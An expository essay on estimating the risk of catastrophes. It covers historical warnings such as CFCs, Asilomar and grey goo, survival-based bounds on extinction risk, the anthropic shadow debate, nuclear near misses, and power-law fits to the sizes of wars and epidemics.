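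Rowland discovered the danger by asking what eventually happens to a CFC molecule. Past experience with refrigerants would not have revealed it, nor would better tests for toxicity or flammability, because CFCs posed little risk of either. Midgley could not have answered Rowland's question in 1930, when nobody had measured the relevant reactions or could detect such faint traces of gas. But he could have reasoned that a gas which reacts with nothing at ground level will accumulate until something destroys it. A rule requiring manufacturers to identify what destroys such a gas before they expand production would have raised concern about CFCs decades earlier. It would also have delayed an unknown number of harmless products, and a single case cannot show whether the delay would have been worth it.

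An earlier warning had also prepared scientists for Molina and Rowland's finding. According to the European Space Agency's profile *Paul J. Crutzen*, Crutzen was one of the first to warn, in the early 1970s, that exhaust from the planned fleets of supersonic airliners could damage the ozone layer. Airlines never bought the large fleets, so nobody learned whether the warning was right. But researchers studying aircraft exhaust had already described a very similar cycle involving nitrogen oxides, and Crutzen was looking into chlorine compounds in 1974 when he received a draft of Molina and Rowland's paper.

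### Recombinant DNA

Some warnings are easy to judge in hindsight. Baum (2014) recalls in *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* that a few of the physicists who built the first atomic bomb worried it might ignite the atmosphere, which it did not. A warning is harder to judge when people acted on it and the harm did not occur, because the danger may have been imaginary or the precautions may have worked.

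In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice DNA from one organism into another, creating what is called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped and spread, and he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten others published a letter in *Science* asking researchers worldwide to pause certain experiments. Some 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. The riskier an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and some experiments required weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside it. The US National Institutes of Health turned these rules into formal guidelines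 in 1976 and relaxed them in stages from 1979.

The feared epidemics never came, and in 2008 Berg wrote in *Nature* that he knew of no recombinant DNA experiment that had endangered public health. Safeguards might explain the first few years of this record, but they poorly explain the later decades, when laboratories did vastly more of this work under much lighter rules. Government scientists also tested the danger directly in 1979 by giving mice live bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. They found that the viral DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus itself. The fear was therefore probably mistaken for ordinary experiments with laboratory *E. coli*.

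That verdict does not extend to genetic engineering as a whole. The participants at Asilomar worried about accidents and largely set aside deliberate weapons. The guidelines at first banned the experiments that looked most dangerous, so the early record cannot show whether those experiments were safe. In 2001, Australian researchers accidentally made a lethal mousepox by adding a gene to a virus. Their result showed that splicing genes could make a germ more dangerous without anyone intending it, as the Asilomar participants had feared, even though the bacteria they were considering had not proved dangerous.

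### Self-replicating nanomachines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything atom by atom, including copies of themselves. He warned that such machines might escape and consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". He calculated that if each machine took 1,000 seconds to copy itself, one machine would double 36 times in ten hours and become more than 68 billion. In under two days, the copies would outweigh the Earth.

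That calculation assumes unlimited energy and raw materials. Some bacteria double almost as fast, but they run out of food long before they could bury the planet. Drexler's real claim was that artificial replicators might be tougher and more efficient than bacteria, and the calculation is no evidence for that. The fear spread widely after the computer scientist Bill Joy took it up in the magazine *Wired* in 2000. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, replied that Drexler's machines were chemically impossible, because mechanical fingers would be too big to place single atoms and would not let go of them afterwards.

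Drexler later played the danger down, though for a different reason. In a 2004 article in the journal *Nanotechnology*, he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need free-roaming replicators. They said a fixed factory that depends on outside supplies would be more efficient and could not replicate out of control, while a machine able to live off the natural environment would be hard to design and of little use to manufacturers. They thought someone might still build such a machine on purpose, but they worried more about new weapons from ordinary molecular factories. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

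Neither explanation of a false alarm fits grey goo. Precautions did not prevent the disaster, and experience did not refute the fear, because nobody has built the self-replicating machine. The engineering argument changed, which removed the reason to expect such an accident. Counting grey goo as a failed prediction therefore means counting a warning that nobody has yet had the chance to test.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

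Two or three famous cases can support almost any view of how trustworthy warnings are, so a systematic count would be valuable. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) attempted one in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Under the precautionary principle, governments should act on a serious suspected danger before they have proof. The paper examined the common objection that this leads to a great many needless regulations.

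The team searched the literature, interviewed experts and collected 88 cases that someone had described as a false alarm. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67 per cent or more) that the risk did not exist. Two of the three team members, Hansen and Tickner, reviewed the cases again in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013). The cases in the chapter's list fall into six classes.

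| Class | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Loss of the ozone layer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Alarm on which no regulator acted | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and autism |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Action against one risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | The American swine flu programme of 1976 |

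The list comes from a 1994 book, published nine years after Farman's report, so its inclusion of ozone is a reason to be cautious about such lists.

The other three false alarms led to a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, restrictions on irradiated food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that came back only mildly. Saccharin causes bladder cancer in rats, but by a mechanism that seems not to operate in people. The swine flu alarm did the most harm. After a new strain infected twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey and killed one of them, President Ford set out to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the programme because of a rare nerve disease among recipients. By mid-December, 107 cases and six deaths had been reported. The epidemic never arrived, but Hansen and Tickner doubt that the decision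 was unreasonable on the evidence of the time, since every earlier new strain had led to a major epidemic. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger became clearer, but the committee never properly discussed this.

The low count of four depends heavily on the definitions. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that the team labelled many highly uncertain risks "real" without any demonstrated harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values, or a statistical association as a proven cause. Showing that something is harmless, by contrast, is very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. They accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently. If half of the 32 unsettled cases turned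 out to be false alarms, the total would rise from 4 to 20, almost a quarter of the list. No regulator restricted the measles vaccine, so the definition also leaves out the scare over it, which was false and did harm.

The choice of cases is a bigger problem. Most of the 88 came from a handful of books by people who thought society worries too much, so the review measures how well their accusations stand up, not what share of all regulations were needless. That share might be lower than in the review if the critics picked their best examples, or higher if most needless rules are too dull for anyone to write about.

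Hansen and Tickner also conclude that false alarms are rare compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. But the ignored warnings in the European Environment Agency's two volumes are also a selection. Every case in the first volume was an ignored warning, and the Agency describes the project as showing how much harm neglecting or misusing precaution can do. The editors invited industry to submit false alarms and received no suitable ones, which is mild evidence that clear examples are scarce. Most of the 88 cases concern foods, medicines and chemicals, which makes them a doubtful guide to engineered diseases or advanced AI.

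### What can be learned from cases

Case histories are most useful for showing how surprises happen. Midgley tested his gas for the faults of the gases it replaced. It was safe in a kitchen because it did not react, and for the same reason it survived long enough to reach the ozone layer. By 2004, when Crutzen published *The Ozone Hole*, the stratosphere held about six times its natural amount of chlorine. Like the lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb, the gas seemed inactive but reacted strongly in conditions its makers had not considered. People assessing a new technology can look for the same pattern by asking where a product ends up and what it does there.

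Harms can also take decades to discover. Forty-four years passed between Midgley's demonstration and the first warning about CFCs, and another eleven before anyone reported the ozone hole. In 1973 a careful analyst could have pointed to more than four decades of use with no known harm to the ozone layer. Where damage builds up slowly, the absence of known harm is weak evidence of safety until a technology has been in use for longer than such damage takes to appear and be noticed.

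However, cases like these cannot show how often technologies cause unforeseen harm or how often warnings prove wrong. Historians write about CFCs because of the damage they did, and few people write about harmless solvents. A list of 20 notorious surprises would imply a base rate of 10 per cent if they came from 200 comparable technologies and 0.1 per cent if they came from 20,000, but nobody has an agreed list of comparable technologies. Warnings pose the same problem, and it is also hard to decide whether cases such as Asilomar and grey goo count as errors. The written record also cannot include a disaster that left nobody alive to write about it.

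## Humanity's survival so far

Humans have never gone extinct, so the risk can't be estimated by counting past cases, but the length of time they have survived limits how high the risk from natural causes can have been. Humans have lasted 200,000 years, and they almost certainly would not have if that risk had been one in a thousand each year.

Let p be the chance of human extinction in any one year. The chance of surviving that year is 1 − p. If p stays the same, the chance of surviving T years is (1 − p)^T, which is almost exactly e^(−pT) when p is small. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used this formula to find how large p could have been before humanity's survival became too unlikely to believe.

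Fossils from Ethiopia show that anatomically modern humans existed about 200,000 years ago. Suppose we reject every value of p that would have given them less than a 10 per cent chance of lasting until now. The limit is the value at which e^(−200,000p) = 0.1, so

p = ln(10) / 200,000 = 2.303 / 200,000 ≈ 1 in 87,000

A more cautious reader might reject only the values that would have made survival a one-in-a-million chance. The logarithm then rises to 13.816 and the limit to about 1 in 14,000. The genus *Homo* has existed for about 2 million years, ten times as long as *Homo sapiens*, which lowers the 10 per cent limit to 1 in 870,000. This lower limit is less secure for a single species, because the genus survived while several of its species died out. By one estimate, the median hominin species lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record.

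The 10 per cent is the chance that humanity would have survived this long if the risk was at the limit, not the chance that the risk is above the limit. The chance that the risk is above the limit also depends on how likely a high risk seemed before taking humanity's survival into account.

The method's great advantage is that it covers every natural hazard at once, including those nobody has thought of. It also works if the risk varied, since the same limit then applies to the average over the period. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also checked the result against other evidence. The highest extinction rate they cite for mammals is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species. Asteroids at least five kilometres wide strike about once in 6 million years, and there have been 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years.

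Only supervolcanoes came close to the limits. By one recent estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres happen once every 17,000 years, far more often than once every 87,000. But such eruptions need not threaten extinction. The largest of the past 2 million years happened at Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago. Archaeologists have found that people in South Africa thrived before and after it.

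In an earlier version of the argument, Beckstead and Ord wrote that humans would probably not have survived a natural risk above 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000 per century, because (1 − 1/500)^2,000 and (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 are both below 2 per cent. The first is 1.8 per cent, but the second, which uses the 1.8 million years of *Homo erectus*, is about 2.7 per cent. The error hardly matters, because a risk of 1 in 4,600 per century would bring the second figure below 2 per cent.

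### The same sum for young technologies

The limits hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen since prehistory. Nuclear weapons date from 1945, so only the years since then, not humanity's full 200,000, are evidence about the risk of nuclear war. For such a short record, the exact formula for the limit at the 10 per cent standard is p = 1 − 0.1^(1/T), where T is the length of the record in years.

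| Record of survival | Years | Yearly risk excluded, 10% standard | Yearly risk excluded, one-in-a-million standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 2,000,000 | above 1 in 870,000 | above 1 in 140,000 |
| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | above 1 in 87,000 | above 1 in 14,000 |
| Nuclear weapons | 81 | above 2.8% | above 16% |
| A technology five years old | 5 | above 37% | above 94% |

The record with nuclear weapons is the clearest numerical illustration that past safety does not carry over to new technologies. Humanity has survived 81 years with them, only just long enough to rule out a yearly extinction risk of 2.8 per cent, which would give a 94 per cent chance of extinction within a century. Ruling out a yearly risk above 1 in 1,000 with the same confidence would take about 2,300 years of survival.

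The actual risk can be far below the upper limit. A kettle design that has been on sale for five years has the same limit of 37 per cent, but nobody worries that it will end the human race, because people know how kettles work. Any confidence about a new technology has to come from similar knowledge.

Some risks are partly natural and partly modern. Air travel could spread a disease that would once have died out in one valley, and a government might mistake an asteroid impact for a nuclear attack and retaliate. The survival record still helps check claims about such mixed risks. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that anyone who puts the yearly chance of extinction from a natural disease above 1 in 1,000 must also believe that modern conditions have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, or by at least 870 if the limit from the whole genus is right.

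### The anthropic shadow

Estimates of extinction risk based on humanity's survival so far may be biased, because only survivors can make them. However dangerous the world is, anyone who does the calculation will find a record of survival. This is called an observer selection effect.

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people underestimate the worst natural hazards because they can only study a past that left survivors. If a thousand planets like the Earth each had a 50 per cent chance of an enormous eruption in a given period, and a 10 per cent chance that their inhabitants would survive one, about 500 would have the eruption and 50 of those would keep their inhabitants. Only 50 of the 550 planets still inhabited, or 9 per cent, would have an eruption in their past, although the true chance was 5.5 times as high.

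If P is the chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the ratio of the true chance to the apparent one is (1 − P + PQ)/Q. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record warrants "no confidence" for events that would certainly kill everyone. They expect the bias mainly for hazards studied through traces on Earth, such as craters and volcanic ash. The bias is smaller for exploding stars, because astronomers can also count those in other galaxies. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid it altogether when they assessed the danger from particle accelerators.

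Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested their limits against this worry. They assumed that a species must pass some threshold, such as language or science, before it can study its own past, and recalculated the limits for humans who had passed it. In their simplest model, the threshold is a single chance event that can happen at any time. Even if that event is extremely unlikely, the 10 per cent limit rises only from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 51,000, and the strict limit from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000.

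The bias stays small because observers in very dangerous worlds have short histories. If a species typically lasts a thousand years and the step typically takes a million, a few lucky species will still take the step, but nearly all of them will do so within their first few thousand years, so their observers would not see a 200,000-year history of survival.

The limits fail only if reaching the threshold takes a fixed and very long time. If nobody could do science before a species was 200,000 years old, every scientist would find at least that much history, whatever the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. With a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 10,000, the chance of lasting 200,000 years is e^(−20), or about 1 in 485 million (they give 1 in 200 million). A defender of the fixed threshold has to accept that humanity was that lucky and that an early start to science was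 even less likely. Modern behaviour such as symbolic art also appeared at very different times, as early as 164,000 years ago in parts of Africa but only about 45,000 years ago in Europe, which suggests that its timing is not fixed.

### Thomas's case against the shadow

The philosopher Teruji Thomas argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that these corrections were never needed. In his view, what people should believe depends on the evidence they have, even if they could not have had different evidence.

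He starts with a man called Jacob, who flips a coin many times to find out how often it lands heads. Jacob's dog has a known chance of barking each time it sees heads, and this time it never barks. The dog's silence would suggest few heads if Jacob had not counted them. Since he has, it gives him no further information about the coin, and he should trust the frequency he observed.

The volcanic version of the example replaces heads with eruptions and barking with extinction. Jill lives on Mars, where people face no risk of extinction, and studies the history of the Earth. She finds a certain frequency of eruptions, none of them fatal. She is in the same position as Jacob and should trust the frequency. Jack lives on Earth and has the same geological data. A fatal eruption would have prevented his existence and not Jill's, but the only difference in what they know is that one of them is Jack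 and the other is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should tell either of them anything about volcanoes. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Toby Crisford uses a similar comparison, with a catastrophe that may turn the sky permanently green instead of killing everyone.

A calculation shows the error in the factor of 5.5. Suppose Jack's record covers eleven periods with one eruption, and he wants to know whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. As before, people survive one eruption in ten.

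- If he takes survival for granted and looks only at the number of eruptions, the record favours the higher chance by about 3.9 to 1. This is the shadow.
- But survival is also evidence. People would get through all eleven periods 39 per cent of the time at the lower chance and only 0.14 per cent of the time at the higher one, which favours the lower chance by about 281 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the lower chance by 281/3.9, or about 72 to 1. Jacob would get exactly the same figure for one head in eleven flips.

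Thomas finds the same omission in the 2019 paper. Its corrected formula assumes that humans survived long enough to become observers, but leaves out the fact that this survival is itself evidence of a low risk. When he includes that evidence, the correction cancels out and the original limits return, even with a fixed threshold of 200,000 years.

Thomas's argument is persuasive, but it assumes a disputed principle, that Jill should match her expectations to the known chances even when the outcome affects how many people will ever live. Thomas (2021) defends a principle of this kind in *Doomsday and Objective Chance*. Some philosophers think she should instead start by imagining that she could be anyone who ever lives. On some versions of that approach, finding out who she is should make her think worlds with fewer people are more likely. The same reasoning leads to the "doomsday argument",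 which infers from humanity's place in its own history that the end may be near. According to Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, people have used that argument to support figures as different as a 20 per cent chance of extinction within a century and a chance below 2.5 per cent over the next 5,100 years.

If Thomas is right, the limits on natural extinction risk need no correction, and geologists can rely on the observed frequency of eruptions and impacts, apart from ordinary problems such as erosion. A disaster with no past cases may still be possible. A coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row probably has a very low chance of heads, but zero, the lowest possible estimate, is almost certainly too low.

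The debate over the anthropic shadow makes little difference for young technologies. If Thomas is right, the 81 years since 1945 count in full as evidence, but they rule out only a yearly extinction risk above 2.8 per cent. If the shadow is real, they rule out even less. For nuclear war short of extinction, there is hardly any shadow to correct for. If 999 in 1,000 nuclear wars would leave survivors, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues gives a correction of at most 0.1 per cent.

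### Near misses

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, so the 2.8 per cent limit also applies to the yearly risk of nuclear war. To get a better estimate, people look at occasions when war nearly broke out. The best known is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles.

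Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use Kennedy's odds of one in three to one in two to argue that man-made risks probably exceed natural ones. If one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the extinction risk in 1962 was at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their strict limit on the natural risk. The one in a thousand is an illustrative assumption, and the comparison uses the most dangerous year. Averaged over all 81 years, assuming no risk in any other year, the yearly extinction risk is between 1 in 160,000 and 1 in 240,000. That is below both limits from the record of *Homo sapiens*, though well above the 1 in 870,000 from the whole genus. The conclusion may well be right, since the true natural risk is probably far below any of these limits, but Kennedy's odds are weak support for it.

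The catastrophe modeller Gordon Woo has proposed a more systematic use of near misses, which Beard and colleagues describe as "counterfactual analysis". Rare disasters are often missing from short records. If an asteroid of a certain size had a 0.4 per cent chance of striking each year, a century of records would contain no strike about two thirds of the time, and a simple count would then put the risk at zero. An analyst can instead estimate how likely each near miss was to end in disaster, add up these probabilities and divide by the number of years. Kennedy's odds for the Cuban missile crisis, between a third and a half, would alone give a yearly risk of nuclear war of 0.4 to 0.6 per cent over 81 years. Martin Hellman's model of a similar crisis breaks the path to war into four steps and estimates each separately.

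The result then depends on the probability of disaster assigned to each near miss, which is a degree of belief. Survival is a weak check on these probabilities. One peaceful outcome hardly tests Kennedy's figure, but if six crises each had a one-in-three chance of ending in war, all six would end peacefully only 9 per cent of the time. For twelve crises the chance is below 1 per cent, so anyone who thinks a dozen near misses were each as dangerous as Cuba has to believe that humanity was extraordinarily lucky.

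A near miss can also be evidence that safeguards work. Suppose a historian finds twenty occasions since 1945 on which nuclear war seemed close. At the 10 per cent standard, twenty escapes rule out only a chance of war above 11 per cent per occasion. Over 81 years, that gives an upper limit of about 2.7 per cent a year, almost the same as the limit from the years without nuclear war alone, so counting near misses adds almost nothing. A long list of near misses could mean that the world is dangerous or that its defences are good, and only the details of how each crisis ended can help show which.

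If Robert Kennedy was right about the risks of deciding within a day, the days of discussion during the Cuban missile crisis reduced the danger. That offers some reassurance about crises that give leaders time to think, but little about a false warning of incoming missiles, which might leave them only minutes. The American and Soviet governments also learned from the crisis and set up a direct communications link in 1963. If the link works as intended, President Kennedy's odds overstate the danger of a similar crisis today.

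## The sizes of past wars, epidemics and attacks

No war or epidemic has killed a billion people, but historians have recorded hundreds of smaller ones. If the frequency of disasters falls in a regular way as their size increases, statisticians can fit a curve to the smaller ones and extend it to sizes that nobody has seen. This is extrapolation, like the engineer's estimate for a seven-metre flood, and the result depends heavily on which curve they choose.

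The usual choice is a power law. Let X be the number of deaths in an event, m the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and a some positive number. The chance that an event kills more than x people is then

P(X > x) = (x/m)^(−a)

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a straight line whose downward slope is a. Making an event ten times larger always divides its chance by the same number, whether the step is from 1,000 deaths to 10,000 or from 100 million to a billion.

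A thin-tailed curve falls much faster. Suppose every event on record killed at least 1,000 people and one in ten killed more than 10,000. A power law with a = 1 fits these facts, and so does an exponential curve on which every additional 9,000 deaths makes an event ten times rarer. Under the power law, one event in 100 kills more than 100,000 people, compared with one in 100 billion under the exponential curve. Beard and colleagues mention one estimate for influenza pandemics that assumes an exponential distribution, while several for other hazards assume power laws.

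Even when event sizes follow a power law, the estimated frequency of the largest events depends heavily on the slope, a. An event a thousand times larger is 32 times rarer if a = 0.5, a thousand times rarer if a = 1, and a million times rarer if a = 2. A small error in a slope measured on small events therefore produces a large error in the estimate for the largest. Beard and colleagues quote a researcher who compared his own estimate for extreme solar storms with another and concluded only that the probability was "somewhere between vanishingly unlikely and surprisingly likely".

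### Wars and the long peace

In the 1940s the British meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson proposed that the sizes of wars follow a power law and that wars break out at random, at a constant average rate. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tested both ideas on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Battle deaths ranged from 1,000, the minimum for the data set, to 16.6 million in the Second World War. A power law with a slope of 0.53 fits the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths. (Clauset reports 1.53 because he uses a form of the curve whose slope is always greater by one.) A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and the gaps between wars look random.

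Clauset then asked whether the decades since the Second World War, often called the long peace, show that war has become less likely. He defined large wars as the top quarter by size, those with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Large wars began every 6.2 years on average from 1823 to 1939, but only five began from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain this difference, he kept the start years of the 95 wars and repeatedly gave each war a size drawn at random from the historical list. About 62 per cent of these artificial histories contained a stretch at least as long and as peaceful as the real one.

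Clauset extended the simulations into the future and found that the post-war pattern would have to last about a hundred years beyond 2003 to count as a real change by the usual statistical standard. Even if no large war at all had followed, that date would come only a few decades sooner. His model also gives a 43 per cent chance of at least one war as deadly as the Second World War in any hundred years.

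The 62 per cent is the chance of finding such a quiet stretch somewhere in 181 years. People who believe in the long peace have independent reasons to start in the 1940s, such as nuclear weapons and new alliances, so a fairer measure is the chance that one particular stretch of 64 years would be this quiet. At the average rate for the whole period, it would contain eight or nine large wars, and a simple calculation that treats wars as random events gives a 15 per cent chance of five or fewer. That is still too high to rule out luck, but it makes the long peace look less ordinary than the 62 per cent suggests. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are too few for a powerful test, and rules out only a dramatic change. He also has no explanation of why the pattern held steady while population, trade and weapons changed so much. Peace in Europe may have coincided with more frequent wars in Africa,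 the Middle East and Southeast Asia.

Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, reached a similar conclusion from a much longer and rougher record. They collected 565 conflicts from AD 1 to 2015 that killed more than 3,000 people, including civilians, and added mass killings by governments such as Stalin's. Their slope is 0.67 for the raw death tolls and 0.63 when they scale each toll up to today's population. Conflicts with at least five million deaths began 93 years apart on average, and the gaps varied so widely that sixty years without one is weak evidence of a change. Cirillo's later claim in *Forecasting* (2020) that a few decades of relative peace mean "nothing statistically" is too strong. Clauset's five large wars are about twice as likely if the rate had halved as if it had stayed the same, which is weak evidence of a decline.

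Many of the ancient figures are guesses. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China may have killed 13 million people, or perhaps a tenth of that, because part of the apparent fall in population may only mean that fewer tax collectors were counting people. Cirillo and Taleb therefore re-estimated the slope 100,000 times, each time leaving out up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random. The slope stayed below 1 in more than 99 per cent of the trials, so the finding of a heavy tail is more secure than any single death toll.

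Clauset's line is a much less reliable guide to wars far larger than any on record. If it continued to a war that killed five billion people, about 1 in 1,260 of the wars above his threshold would kill at least that many. His estimate of the slope has a margin of error of 0.07 either way, which puts the share anywhere from 1 in 490 to 1 in 3,200. These figures also assume that the line stays straight up to a death toll 300 times that of the worst war he studied.

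### Why the average misleads

People often summarise a risk by its average. An average works well for quantities such as adult height, because no single person is tall enough to noticeably change the average of a large crowd. Clauset imagines Americans whose heights have the same average as now but follow a power law. About 180 million of them would be only 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone measuring them in random order would record long runs of tiny people and then a giant whose height suddenly changed the average.

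With a slope of 0.5, an event a hundred times larger is ten times rarer, so events of that size do ten times as much harm in total. Another hundredfold increase in size multiplies the total harm by ten again. Whenever the slope is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite, and the average of any real sample tends to rise as the sample grows. A short record usually lacks the most harmful events, so its average is usually too low.

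A single epidemic can strongly affect the average death toll. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, list 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll is 76,000, but the average is 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for nearly 40 per cent of the deaths, and without it the average would fall to about 3 million.

An infinite average cannot be right for deaths, because an event cannot kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb deal with this by stretching the scale before they fit the curve. If L is the smallest toll that counts and H is the world's population, they replace each toll Y by

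Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

This changes almost nothing for past events. With a population of 7.7 billion, a toll of 150 million becomes about 151.5 million. But a toll of half the population, 3.85 billion, becomes 5.3 billion, and as Y approaches the whole population, Z grows without limit. Statisticians can properly fit a power law with no upper limit to Z and then convert the result back into deaths, which gives a finite average. Cirillo and Taleb call this average the "shadow mean" because it includes harm from events that the curve implies but the record lacks. For conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, scaled to today's population, the shadow mean is 36.9 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 17.7 million. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, it is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million.

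The conversion ensures that no estimate exceeds the number of people alive, but it adds no information about events near that limit. No conflict in Cirillo and Taleb's data killed more than 19 per cent of humanity, so the part of the shadow mean that comes from larger wars depends on assuming that the same curve continues up to the entire population.

To fit the curve, they use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest events in a record. Dutch engineers used it to decide how high to build sea dykes. Its central result is that, for a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which events exceed a high enough threshold all follow one family of curves, whatever the smaller events look like. If u is the threshold and w the excess over it,

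P(X − u > w, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. When ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with a = 1/ξ. An analyst can therefore study only the large events and ignore the many small ones, whose causes may differ, but this leaves a much smaller sample.

### Epidemics

Only 25 of the 72 epidemics exceed the threshold of 200,000 deaths. For these, Cirillo and Taleb find a slope of about 0.62, with a margin of error from 0.47 to 0.91, and they accept that more data might raise the slope above 1. The death tolls are also uncertain. The list gives 137.5 million deaths for the Black Death, or 35 per cent of humanity by its own population figures, whereas other estimates are nearer a tenth. It gives only 133,500 for Covid-19 because the paper dates from April 2020. When Cirillo and Taleb varied every toll at random by up to 20 per cent, the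 slope stayed below 1 each time, but estimates for the Black Death differ by much more than 20 per cent.

The choice of curve is also open to dispute. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) fits the same 72 epidemics with a log-normal curve, which bends gradually downwards where a power law stays straight. The two fit about equally well. The comment's power law, which starts at 33,000 deaths, has a slope of only 0.34, little more than half of Cirillo and Taleb's figure, so the choice of threshold matters a good deal too. If the comment's curves are extended to a billion deaths, the power law implies that about 1 in 60 epidemics would be that deadly, and the log-normal about 1 in 400. The existing data cannot settle which curve is right, because the two diverge only at death tolls that hardly any epidemics have reached.

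Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, used a more uniform record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945, of which 182 have known death tolls and durations. They measured each epidemic's intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population. They did not need to stretch the scale because intensity has no fixed upper limit: a disease that killed everyone in a week would have a higher intensity than one that took a year. Their slope is 0.71, and the curve fits intensities spanning a factor of almost 10,000.

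Most extreme value studies assume that events arrive at a constant rate. Marani and colleagues found that the number of epidemics per year had varied ninefold, so they kept the distribution of epidemic intensity fixed but let the rate change. By their estimate, an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza was a once-in-91-years event at the time and is now a once-in-400-years event. Assuming a constant rate would have given 235 years for both. If new diseases emerged three times as often, as some recent trends suggest they might, the current interval would shrink from 400 years to 127. Some of the variation in the rate may come from better record-keeping, which Marani and colleagues think mostly affects the early centuries.

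In a conference abstract on the same work, Marani and colleagues estimate that a pandemic killing most of the world's people would recur in less than 12,000 years on average if a vaccine took a year to arrive. Their published slope gives a similar figure. A pandemic that killed half of humanity in a year would be about 88 times as intense as the 1918 influenza, and 88^0.71 is about 24, so the average interval would grow from 400 years to about 9,600. But no epidemic in their data came near that intensity, and history is too short to check the result. If such a pandemic struck once every 12,000 years on average, there would be about a two-in-three chance of finding none in five thousand years of written history.

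### Biological attacks

For biological attacks the record is thinner still. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, took their slopes from earlier studies and called the method "naive power law extrapolation". Their calculation for terrorism has four steps:

1. Assume one biological attack a year, roughly the recent rate.
2. Use a slope of 0.5, from data on attacks with chemical and biological weapons.
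3. Calculate the share of attacks that would kill more than five billion people: (5,000,000,000)^(−0.5), or about 14 in a million.
4. Assume that one in ten of those would lead to extinction.

The result is a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. For war, they used a slope of 0.41 from 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. They assumed that a new war starts every two years and attributed a tenth of the very worst wars to biological weapons. They again assumed that one in ten of these would end in extinction, and got a yearly risk of 0.5 in a million.

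Both calculations set m at one death, which is doubtful. Only one of the 42 bioterrorist incidents they count between 1972 and 2014 killed anybody, the American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five. If the curve applies only to attacks that kill, the rate is nearer one in forty years and the terrorism estimate falls about fortyfold. Setting m at one death makes the war estimate too low, since a clash that kills one person is not a war. Setting it at 1,000, the minimum in Clauset's data, makes that estimate 17 times higher. The slope matters just as much, because changing it by 0.1 alters the result of such a long extrapolation about ninefold. Millett and Snyder-Beattie say that their figures could be wrong by many orders of magnitude, and they use them only for rough comparisons of cost.

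| Study | Events | Slope, a | How much rarer an event 1,000 times larger is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Wars between states, 1823–2003 | 0.53 | 39 times |
| Cirillo and Taleb | Armed conflicts, AD 1–2015 | 0.63 to 0.67 | 80 to 100 times |
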